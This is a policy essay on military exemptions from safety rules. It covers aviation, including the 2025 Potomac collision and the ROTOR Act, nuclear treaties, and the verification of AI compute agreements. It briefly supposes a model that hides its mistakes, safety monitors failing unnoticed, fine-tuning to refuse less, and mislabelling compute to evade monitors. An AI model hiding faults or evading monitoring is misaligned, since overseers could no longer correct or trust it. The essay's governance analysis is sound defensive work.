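Biodefence would be the hardest case for a narrow rule. The US state laws on frontier AI count help with biological weapons as a catastrophic risk but exclude lawful federal activity. If a federal laboratory used a model to redesign a pathogen and called the work defensive, whether the exclusion applied could depend on how much weapons work a government may do in the name of protection, which is the question the 2001 projects raised.

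## Safety rules that exempt the military in aviation and nuclear power

Unlike the weapons conventions, most safety treaties don't regulate what armies do. The main treaties on civil aviation and nuclear power have exempted the military for decades, although airliners share the sky with military aircraft and some of the material in civilian nuclear plants could be used in a bomb. Both fields therefore have a long record of how civilian safety rules fare when the military is exempt.

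### What "due regard" demands

The Chicago Convention of 1944 is the founding treaty of international civil aviation. Under Article 3, it applies to civil aircraft but not to "state aircraft", which include those in military, customs and police service. But the same article says governments must have "due regard for the safety of navigation of civil aircraft" when they issue regulations for their state aircraft.

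The convention does not define "due regard". The wording suggests that a government must take civil aircraft into account when it writes its military flying rules, but does not have to copy the civilian rules or reach any particular level of safety. The duty falls on the government, not directly on the pilot.

Armed forces have made the phrase more specific. Over the high seas, an American military pilot may leave the civilian air traffic system and fly "due regard", which means taking responsibility for keeping clear of every other aircraft. US rules allow this only under certain conditions, such as when the weather is clear enough to see other traffic or the aircraft carries a radar good enough to keep it clear of others. These conditions are much easier to check than the treaty's phrase, but the military wrote them.

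Enforcement is weak. Only another government can bring a complaint under the convention, and the complaint goes to the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. In May 2025 the council found that Russia had broken the convention in the 2014 downing of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, and Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice. That case relied on a more specific article, which bars using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. No government seems to have won a case on due regard alone.

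### The collision over the Potomac

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. In *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, calls it the country's deadliest aviation accident since November 2001.

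The helicopter was on a pilot's annual evaluation flight with night vision goggles. It was following a published helicopter route down the river when the control tower asked the jet to land on a different runway, whose approach path crossed that route. Even if both aircraft had flown as the charts recommended, the helicopter would have passed only about 75 feet below the jet. It was actually flying at about 278 feet, above the route's 200-foot limit.

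The helicopter's instructor pilot twice told the tower that the crew could see the jet. Investigators concluded that the crew had not positively identified it among the lights of several aircraft. The tower told the crew to pass behind the jet, but someone in the helicopter briefly pressed a microphone switch and blocked those words.

### The exemption from broadcasting

The rule concerns a system called ADS-B. ADS-B Out broadcasts an aircraft's position, altitude and speed at least once a second. ADS-B In receives other aircraft's broadcasts and can warn pilots about those aircraft. Since 2020 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has required ADS-B Out in most controlled airspace, including around major airports. It had never required ADS-B In.

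Military aircraft must normally broadcast too, unless the FAA has authorised them not to during a "sensitive government mission". American law is stricter than the Chicago Convention on this point, because it covers the military by default and exempts particular missions. But the Pentagon interpreted the exemption broadly. It considered the evaluation flight sensitive because of its routes and landing sites, so the helicopter did not have to broadcast.

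The crew apparently tried to turn on ADS-B Out anyway. About eight minutes before the collision, they switched the helicopter's transponder to a mode that should have enabled it, according to *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026). Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, told senators that the crew had probably wanted the tower and other aircraft to see them in busy airspace. Under Army procedures, crews were not supposed to change transponder modes in flight. The switch had no effect because the transponder had been misconfigured, probably when the Army installed it in April 2023. There was no record of the helicopter broadcasting since then.

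The Army then found wrong settings on several other helicopters in the battalion. It had no routine procedure for checking the settings. The exemption may help explain why nobody noticed, since a unit that often flies without broadcasting has fewer chances to discover that its equipment isn't transmitting. The NTSB did not draw that connection, though, and blamed an inadequate check after installation and the lack of regular inspections.

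The missing broadcast did not contribute to the accident. The tower could already see the helicopter on radar, and the jet had no ADS-B In to receive a broadcast. NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) lists the FAA's failures first among the probable causes. The FAA put a helicopter route close to a landing path, did not regularly review the route and ignored warnings. The probable causes also include the overworked tower team, the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the jet, and the Army's failure to teach its pilots how far off their altimeters could be.

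| What went wrong | Who was responsible | Link to a military exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Helicopter route ran close to a landing path | FAA | None |
| Heavy reliance on pilots seeing and avoiding each other | FAA, with the Army and other operators | None |
| Helicopter flew above the route's limit | Army | Possible, through safety-management rules |
| Helicopter did not broadcast its position | Army | Direct, but it did not contribute |
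| Jet could not receive broadcasts | FAA, which had not required it | None |

### The exemption that mattered more

The military's exemption from safety management rules is less well known but probably did more harm. ICAO standards and FAA rules require airlines to run a safety management system, which collects data on hazards such as near misses so that airlines can address them before they cause deaths, but neither applies to the military's domestic flights.

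The Army was slowly building its own system. The Pentagon's rules already required programmes for monitoring flight data, collecting pilots' safety reports and observing crews in flight. The helicopter's brigade had none that met the requirements, and an Army official testified that the mandate to monitor flight data had no funding. The battalion's safety officer estimated that he spent a quarter of his time on aviation safety and the rest on matters such as workplace health. An inspection two months before the collision nevertheless rated the battalion's safety management 94% compliant.

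The Army did not use data that showed the danger. Between January 2018 and February 2025, helicopters on the two routes around the airport came within 500 feet of an aeroplane 348 times. Homendy said the Army would probably have noticed its helicopters flying too high if it had analysed its own flight data. The NTSB listed the Army's incomplete safety management system as a contributing factor.

Civilian rules might not have prevented the collision. The FAA's air traffic organisation had a safety management system and access to far more data than the Army did, but it also missed the risk. Controllers had proposed moving or removing the route after a near miss in 2013, but their superiors did not act. The airline also had an approved safety management system, but it lacked the radar data that would have shown how often aircraft came close to each other.

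The broadcasting rule for civilians had not weakened either. The FAA did not relax it because military aircraft could ignore it. But the exemption reduced the protection that civilians got from complying, since Homendy points out that collision-warning systems using ADS-B work best when every aircraft broadcasts all the time. An airline that paid for a receiver would still have had an incomplete picture of nearby traffic. (Ground stations fill in some of the gaps by relaying radar positions.)

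Civilian authorities failed to require ADS-B In receivers, although the NTSB had urged the FAA to do so since 2008. In 2012, Congress ordered the FAA to start writing such a rule, then repealed the order in 2018. In November 2024, the FAA still said its existing requirements were adequate. The NTSB report does not suggest that the military exemption influenced any of these decisions.

### How the Army and Congress responded

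In April 2025 the Army ordered checks of its aircraft's transponders, including whether they broadcast ADS-B. It also made its database of near misses easier to use for aviation, and had already told all its commands to comply fully with its new safety management system by the end of 2030. The NTSB asked the Army to go further by monitoring helicopter flight data and checking transponders at least once a year, and asked the Pentagon to let crews turn on ADS-B Out in flight. The NTSB cannot compel anyone to follow its recommendations. Daleo (2026), in *Congress Strikes Deal on ADS-B Legislation*, reports that 47 of the 50 it made after the collision were still open on 7 December 2026.

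Congress took almost two years to agree on a bill, and the military provisions were among the last settled. In mid-November 2026, lawmakers had a deal on ADS-B In but were still negotiating over military aviation, as Walsh (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*. The two armed services committees and the two committees that oversee aviation announced a final agreement on 7 December. The next day, Scripps News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms to prevent another DC midair collision* (2026) described the bill as ready for a vote.

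The bill, the ROTOR Act, would narrow the exemption. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026), routine flights, proficiency flights and flights carrying other federal officials would no longer count as sensitive missions. An evaluation flight like the one in January 2025 would probably have to broadcast. The FAA would have a year to change its rules and would then review the exceptions annually. Congress's audit office would compare how often agencies used the exemption before and after the change.

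By the end of 2031, aircraft that must broadcast would also have to carry ADS-B In, including military aircraft, according to Daleo. This requirement addresses the collision more directly than the narrower exemption. In the NTSB's simulation, a receiver with spoken alerts would have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before impact and again at 35 seconds. The crew's actual equipment said only "Traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds before impact.

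The committee's Democratic members said in a press release that the military "exploited" the exemption. That may fairly describe how widely the military used it, but the exemption did not cause this accident. Congress is fixing a real weakness that the investigation happened to expose.

### Nuclear plants and military material

The military exclusions in nuclear law separate military from civilian activity more cleanly than those in aviation law, because most military reactors and bomb material are at different sites from civilian ones. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, covers only land-based civilian power plants. Its members report on their plants every three years and question each other's reports. The convention does not cover naval reactors or plants that make material for weapons.

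A companion treaty on spent fuel and radioactive waste also excludes military programmes, but it covers military waste once a state permanently transfers it to an exclusively civilian programme. A government can also choose to put its military waste under the treaty earlier. The preamble adds that states should manage the excluded waste in line with the treaty's objectives, which is close to a duty of due regard but not binding.

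Security against theft has its own treaty, the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which covers material in peaceful use. Its preamble recognises that military material also needs protection, but expresses only an understanding that states will give it "stringent physical protection".

Most of the material that could go into a bomb is therefore outside the convention. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, recently estimated world stocks at roughly 1,250 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 550 tonnes of separated plutonium. About four-fifths of this total is outside civilian programmes, including nearly all the uranium and somewhat less than half the plutonium. The figures are uncertain, mainly because Russia has not published the size of its uranium stock.

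Voluntary reporting fills only a little of this gap. The United States and Britain have published totals for their military stocks. In 2016, for example, the United States declared that it had 585.6 tonnes of highly enriched uranium as of September 2013. Nine countries agreed in 1997 to publish yearly plutonium figures, but only for civilian plutonium. None of these figures shows how well countries guard the material. A 2004 Security Council resolution requires every state to protect such material, without a general military exemption, but it requires only "appropriate effective" measures and sets no standard for them.

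Exempting the military did not weaken the civilian rules. The physical protection convention at first dealt mainly with the international transport of nuclear material. An amendment that took effect in 2016 extended it to civilian nuclear material in domestic use and storage, and to civilian nuclear facilities, while still excluding military material. Governments made the civilian rule much stricter without having to decide how to treat their weapons programmes.

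Civilian nuclear safety rules have met resistance for reasons unrelated to the military. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, Switzerland proposed an amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety to strengthen the duty to upgrade existing plants. In 2015 the members settled for a non-binding declaration. The dispute was about older civilian reactors and the slow process of ratifying an amendment.

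The excluded military sites have had serious security failures. In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee and reached the building that stores its highly enriched uranium. The physical protection convention would not have covered the plant even after its amendment. The break-in did not lower the security standards at civilian sites.

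There is no clear case in either field of a military exemption weakening the civilian rule itself. This is some evidence against criticism of similar exemptions for AI, though nobody can know how strict the civilian rules would have become without the exemptions. The nuclear comparison is also weaker for frontier models, because a bank and an army can use copies of the same model. Airspace shared by civilian and military aircraft is a closer comparison, and there the exemption did make the civilian rule less effective.

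### What due regard might mean for military AI

A due-regard clause would exempt armies from civilian AI law. It would require governments writing their own rules for military AI to consider the safety of civilians who use the same models or networks. As in the Chicago Convention, the phrase would probably achieve little on its own, so national rules would have to define it.

AI safety rules could base the military exemption on the mission instead of the institution, as the ROTOR Act would do for flights, so that a ministry's routine work stayed under civilian rules.

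Another could be to report faults in shared models to the supplier. An army that found that a model hid its mistakes would describe the fault but not the operation. Such reporting can work without penalties. Helicopter operators around Washington mostly did not know that they were setting off collision alarms in airliners, and one of them changed its procedures after it found out. Removing an exclusion would not by itself create a way to report faults, since the FAA had no process for telling operators about the alarms even though civilian rules covered both the tower and the airlines.

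Military agents on civilian networks would need the most specific rules. An agent that searches for weaknesses in an enemy's systems could damage a hospital that uses the same cloud provider. The American conditions for flying "due regard" suggest a way to limit this risk. An army could restrict such an agent to situations where its operators can watch and stop it in real time, or where technical barriers keep it away from civilian systems.

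Armies should also check that safeguards work after installation. The Black Hawk's transponder had not transmitted for 21 months without anyone noticing, and a filter or monitoring tool on a classified network could also fail unnoticed. Testing these tools on delivery and after each update would be cheap, and the results could stay secret.

Independent investigation would be the hardest part to copy. The NTSB could investigate an Army helicopter because it had hit a civilian airliner, and the agency published its findings on the Army's training, equipment and safety staff. By contrast, the Pentagon investigated the Minab school strike itself and kept the results secret. An AI investigator could have powers similar to the NTSB's when a shared model harmed civilians at home, even if a military user caused the harm. Governments would be much less likely to accept such an investigator for operations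 abroad, where the people at greatest risk have no claim on the country that runs the model.

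## Whether anyone can check which uses are exempt

A bank and an air force can run identical copies of a frontier model on the same kind of chip, so an exemption for military use depends largely on what each user says it is doing. An exemption for military aircraft is much easier to check, because an observer can tell a Black Hawk from an airliner by sight.

States have had this problem with many dual-use technologies. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) tries to explain why arms control agreements cover some of them and not others.

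### Distinguishability and integration

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it between uses. When distinguishability is low, a state can pass off military use as civilian, so its rivals need better intelligence or more intrusive inspections to detect cheating.

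Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the civilian economy. Technologies with many uses and a low unit cost tend to be highly integrated. High integration makes each inspection more dangerous for the country being inspected. An inspector looking for banned armed drones at a drone factory may also learn the weaknesses of permitted ones, or which civilian plants to bomb in a war.

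States need more inspection when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, but inspection reveals more sensitive information when the technology is deeply integrated into military and civilian activities. Vaynman and Volpe expect agreements to fail where both conditions hold, which they call a "dead zone."

| Distinguishability | Integration | Main obstacle | Example | Result |
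|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Little from the technology | Long-range missiles from about 1970 | US–Soviet limits, at first without on-site inspection |
| Low | Low | Detecting cheating | Nuclear technology | A treaty with intrusive inspections |
| High | High | Protecting secrets | Warships between the world wars | Limits that each navy checked through its own intelligence |
| Low | High | Both | Anti-satellite weapons after 1970 | No agreement |

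Nuclear technology shows that countries can reach a deal even when civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, but a country can let inspectors see all of it without revealing much about its tanks or aircraft.

Military and civilian uses of a technology can also become easier to tell apart. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze on long-range missiles, partly because Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. The Americans wanted to inspect both missile and space launch sites, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s both countries kept their missiles in underground silos, which look nothing like a space centre, and the Americans stopped asking for inspections.

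### How well the theory fits the record

Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons, from firearms to cyber weapons. Some changed category over time, so there were 29 cases in total. Five were in the dead zone: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology after 1970. The only agreement covering any of them was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

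The cases fit the theory, but the test is fairly easy to pass. The theory predicts "modest" prospects for the two mixed categories, so either a success or a failure there can fit. States agreed to the Biological Weapons Convention, but it still counts in the theory's favour because nobody can verify compliance. Only two cases had both high distinguishability and low integration, too few to show much about the easiest category.

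The strongest evidence comes from the talks on anti-satellite weapons. Early satellites did only a few jobs, and American intelligence could usually work out what a Soviet one was for. During the 1970s and 1980s, armed forces came to rely on satellites for targeting and navigation, and businesses used them for shipping and surveys. Spacecraft also became better at meeting and docking in orbit, and a craft that can approach a satellite to repair it can use the same ability to destroy one.

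The Carter administration began talks on banning anti-satellite weapons in 1978, although its officials expected verification to be extremely difficult. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans considered the shuttle civilian but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check that, and they suspected the Soviets of hiding weapons on satellites. The talks had stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended détente in December 1979. In June of that year, the same two governments signed a treaty on long-range missiles, which were much easier to identify.

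The Soviet Union made new proposals in the early 1980s, and the United States rejected them. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons was impossible to verify, because craft built for other missions could also attack satellites. Inspections might have helped, but the administration said giving the Soviets access to American space systems could "create an unacceptable risk" of exposing sensitive information. Talks in the late 1980s also failed, although the two countries agreed to detailed inspections of missiles in the same period.

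That contrast with missiles is persuasive because the two governments and much of the politics were the same in both cases. Still, the United States successfully tested its own anti-satellite weapon in 1985. Verification was a real problem, but it may also have been a convenient reason to reject a ban the administration did not want.

### Where frontier models fit

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. They think military AI will look much like civilian AI from the outside, and that inspecting it closely enough to tell the difference could expose other weapons and commercial products. They advise managing behaviour instead of capability. States would agree on what nobody may do with AI and watch for the effects of a breach, without counting or inspecting models, but they could respond only after the damage was done.

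That drawback matters a good deal for safety norms because most of them apply before any harm occurs. Observers can check compliance with a rule against attacking hospitals by watching behaviour, but they can't check this way whether developers tested a model for deception before release.

The forecast also goes beyond the evidence, because the 24 technologies are all weapons or weapon platforms. Vaynman and Volpe left out components and enabling technologies, including semiconductors and high-performance computers, which they rate as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. They reasoned that states had little to gain from limiting them, so counting the lack of agreements would have overstated the support for the theory. A frontier model that summarises intelligence reports is more like those excluded technologies than like a missile. Governments may have more to gain from limiting AI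 if they come to fear losing control of it, but the theory has not been tested on an enabling technology that states badly wanted to restrict.

Even so, frontier models fit the dead zone well. A model's weights don't show what it is for. Military and civilian versions can share the same expensive pre-training, and a supplier can cheaply fine-tune one into the other. Extra copies cost little, and armed forces use the models for everything from office work to intelligence.

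*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) applied the theory to each stage of a model's life cycle. Hickey, who worked at OpenAI, rated distinguishability as very low for algorithms, low for training data, low to medium for computing power, and medium for software. It was high only for hardware, such as a missile or drone that contains a model. Hickey also judged that armed forces had barely begun to use such models, so progress in civilian models brought little military benefit. That judgment is out of date now that US forces have used Claude within a targeting system in a war.

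Training a frontier model is easier to observe than using one because it requires thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity and cooling, all in buildings that satellites can photograph. Most proposals for an international agreement therefore start with the data centre.

### What a monitor would learn from a data centre

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let monitors check them. Both could keep developing AI, but each would get some warning of what the other was doing.

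One cluster of chips may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes at once. To confirm the size of a declared run, a monitor might need to know how many chips the site has, how they are connected, how heavily they are used and for what. The monitor could also learn from this how fast the country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work.

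Daley argues that these problems worsen each other. A government that fears spying restricts what monitors may see, so its rival is less sure that it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement then cite this uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which revive the fear of spying. Better AI makes the cycle worse because AI that helps monitors find violations also helps them infer secrets from harmless-looking records.

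Technical evidence cannot settle how much checking is enough. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

As a remedy, Daley proposes "filterability". Monitoring equipment would report whether a site had complied and as little else as possible, and the inspected country could check what the equipment had collected and kept. Researchers have reduced leaks of other information in a few small verification tasks, but Daley concedes that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile state.

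### How much an exemption could hide

A simple calculation shows what a military exemption could do to an agreement of this kind. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and uses 40% of that capacity on average. The cluster then performs:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second

A training run of 10^26 operations would take the cluster about 29 days, so it could complete between 12 and 13 in a year. If military computing is exempt and the company labels a third of the year's computing time military, about four of those runs would not have to be declared.

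The same exemption lets more training runs through when the threshold is lower, so a lower threshold is less strict than it looks. The lowest threshold below comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which proposes banning any training run above it.

| Threshold in operations | Where it comes from | Time for one run | Runs in a third of a year |
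|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | US state laws on frontier AI | 29 days | About 4 |
| 10^25 | EU presumption of systemic risk | 2.9 days | About 42 |
| 10^24 | Scher and colleagues' proposed ban | 7 hours | About 420 |

These are upper limits, because a military customer would probably spend much of its computing time running finished models, not training new ones. None of the existing laws exempts a share of a data centre's time, so the calculation would apply to a future agreement that combined a computing threshold with a military exclusion.

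Finding the cluster would be easier than checking what it is used for. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) relies on an analysis suggesting that investigators can detect sites with about 10,000 leading chips, a tenth of the number here. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests borrowing the IAEA's practice of checking building designs, so that nobody can add a hidden room full of chips. Neither measure would reveal that the company had declared the site but mislabelled the work done there.

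There is also no easy way to check whether a use is exempt. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), existing rules have no independent technical means of confirming even the amount of computing a developer reports. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power readings alone limit undeclared computing only weakly. The purpose of computing is even harder to measure, because chips do the same arithmetic for civilian and military users.

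### Include the military or leave it out

The theory gives reasons both for and against the military exclusion. If an agreement covers military computing, monitors need access to the places where they could learn the most damaging secrets, and governments may refuse to sign. An exemption requires monitors to tell military work from civilian work, which they mostly cannot do, so the threshold may restrict very little.

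Scher and colleagues accept the risks of including military uses. Their agreement would ban any group of more than 16 leading chips outside monitored facilities, so it would not allow a secret military cluster. They concede that verification could leak sensitive information and that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

A rule that includes the military is easier to check because monitors only have to measure how much computing took place. If military uses are exempt, monitors must also establish what the computing was for.

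Proposed hardware is better suited to measuring how much computing a chip does than to identifying its purpose. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a tamper-resistant processor that would sit beside an AI chip and verify what the chip had done. In principle, a secret laboratory could use it to prove that it was not training a powerful model, without revealing its work. But Aarne and Petrie think it would be difficult for a chip to detect whether it was controlling a drone at all, let alone whether the drone was "dropping packages or bombs".

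Rival states don't yet trust any such processor. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), if they don't trust the monitoring, they may insist on seeing every workload or having chips switched off under inspection. An army would be even less likely to accept either demand.

### Making exempt uses easier to tell apart

The missile talks suggest that states can make military and civilian uses easier to tell apart by changing how they deploy a technology. For AI, they could simply keep military and civilian computing in different buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, so that inspectors can visit without seeing anything else. This would protect secrets at civilian sites, but it would also make military sites an obvious place for a government to hide a training run.

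A good measurement can also help inspectors tell what is banned from what is allowed. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from their warheads. No comparable measurement exists for the purpose a model is used for.

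Hickey suggests several other ways to make uses easier to distinguish:

- Developers could build specialised military models that differ clearly from commercial ones.
- States could limit which weapons may contain a model, since weapons are easier to identify than software.
- States could test each other's models under an arrangement like the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly over each other's territory.
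- They could ban a few dangerous abilities outright, such as a model's ability to copy itself.

Limits on weapons are the most practical of these, because inspectors can see the weapon. They would still find it hard to confirm which model was inside, as Hickey admits. Such limits also would not cover a model used in an office to plan operations. Specialised military models would help more, but armed forces are currently buying general ones. Sharing tests of public models is easy and reveals little, but a government would probably keep secret any test showing that a model could find a rival's mobile missile launchers.

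An exemption may be more useful if it depends on something monitors have a better chance of detecting. An agreement could exempt the military's use of finished models but require a declaration of every large training run, whoever ordered it. Monitors would then have to distinguish training from use, which is difficult but more realistic than distinguishing military from civilian activity. An army could keep its uses of a model secret but would have to disclose that it was training a large one, which some governments would still find unacceptable.

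Such a rule would also miss a lot. Fine-tuning a model to refuse less takes far too little computing to reach any of these thresholds. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) points out that Ukraine's armed forces use models about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models. Daley adds that models can gain new abilities by computing for longer when they answer, without being trained again.

Another option is to cap the share of computing time that is exempt. In the example above, one run of 10^26 operations takes about 8% of the cluster's annual computing time. A cap of 7% would leave too little exempt time for a full run there, although a government could still combine exempt time from several sites. Monitors would have to measure the amount of exempt computing but would not need to know its purpose.

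### Which evidence would separate the two views

No international agreement yet limits AI training by computing power, so there is no direct evidence on whether including the military in such an agreement would do more harm than exempting it. The UN's resolutions on civilian and military AI provide little evidence on this because they did not involve inspections.

If including military data centres is the bigger obstacle, we would expect governments to accept monitoring at commercial data centres and reject the same monitoring at military ones. Their reasons for rejecting it would matter too. Daley wants countries to test monitoring equipment together before their negotiating positions harden, and to measure what information it leaks. If governments dropped their objections after the tests showed that little leaked, fear of disclosure would have been the real problem. If they still refused,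 they probably wanted to keep their freedom to train military models, and better equipment would not change that.

If the exclusion is the bigger problem, the share of computing time labelled military should jump once a threshold takes effect, without a matching rise in what armed forces buy. Large models might also appear that no declared training run could have produced. The aviation bill before Congress would require a similar before-and-after comparison for exempt flights. To make that comparison for AI, data centre operators would have to start recording the military share before any threshold applied.
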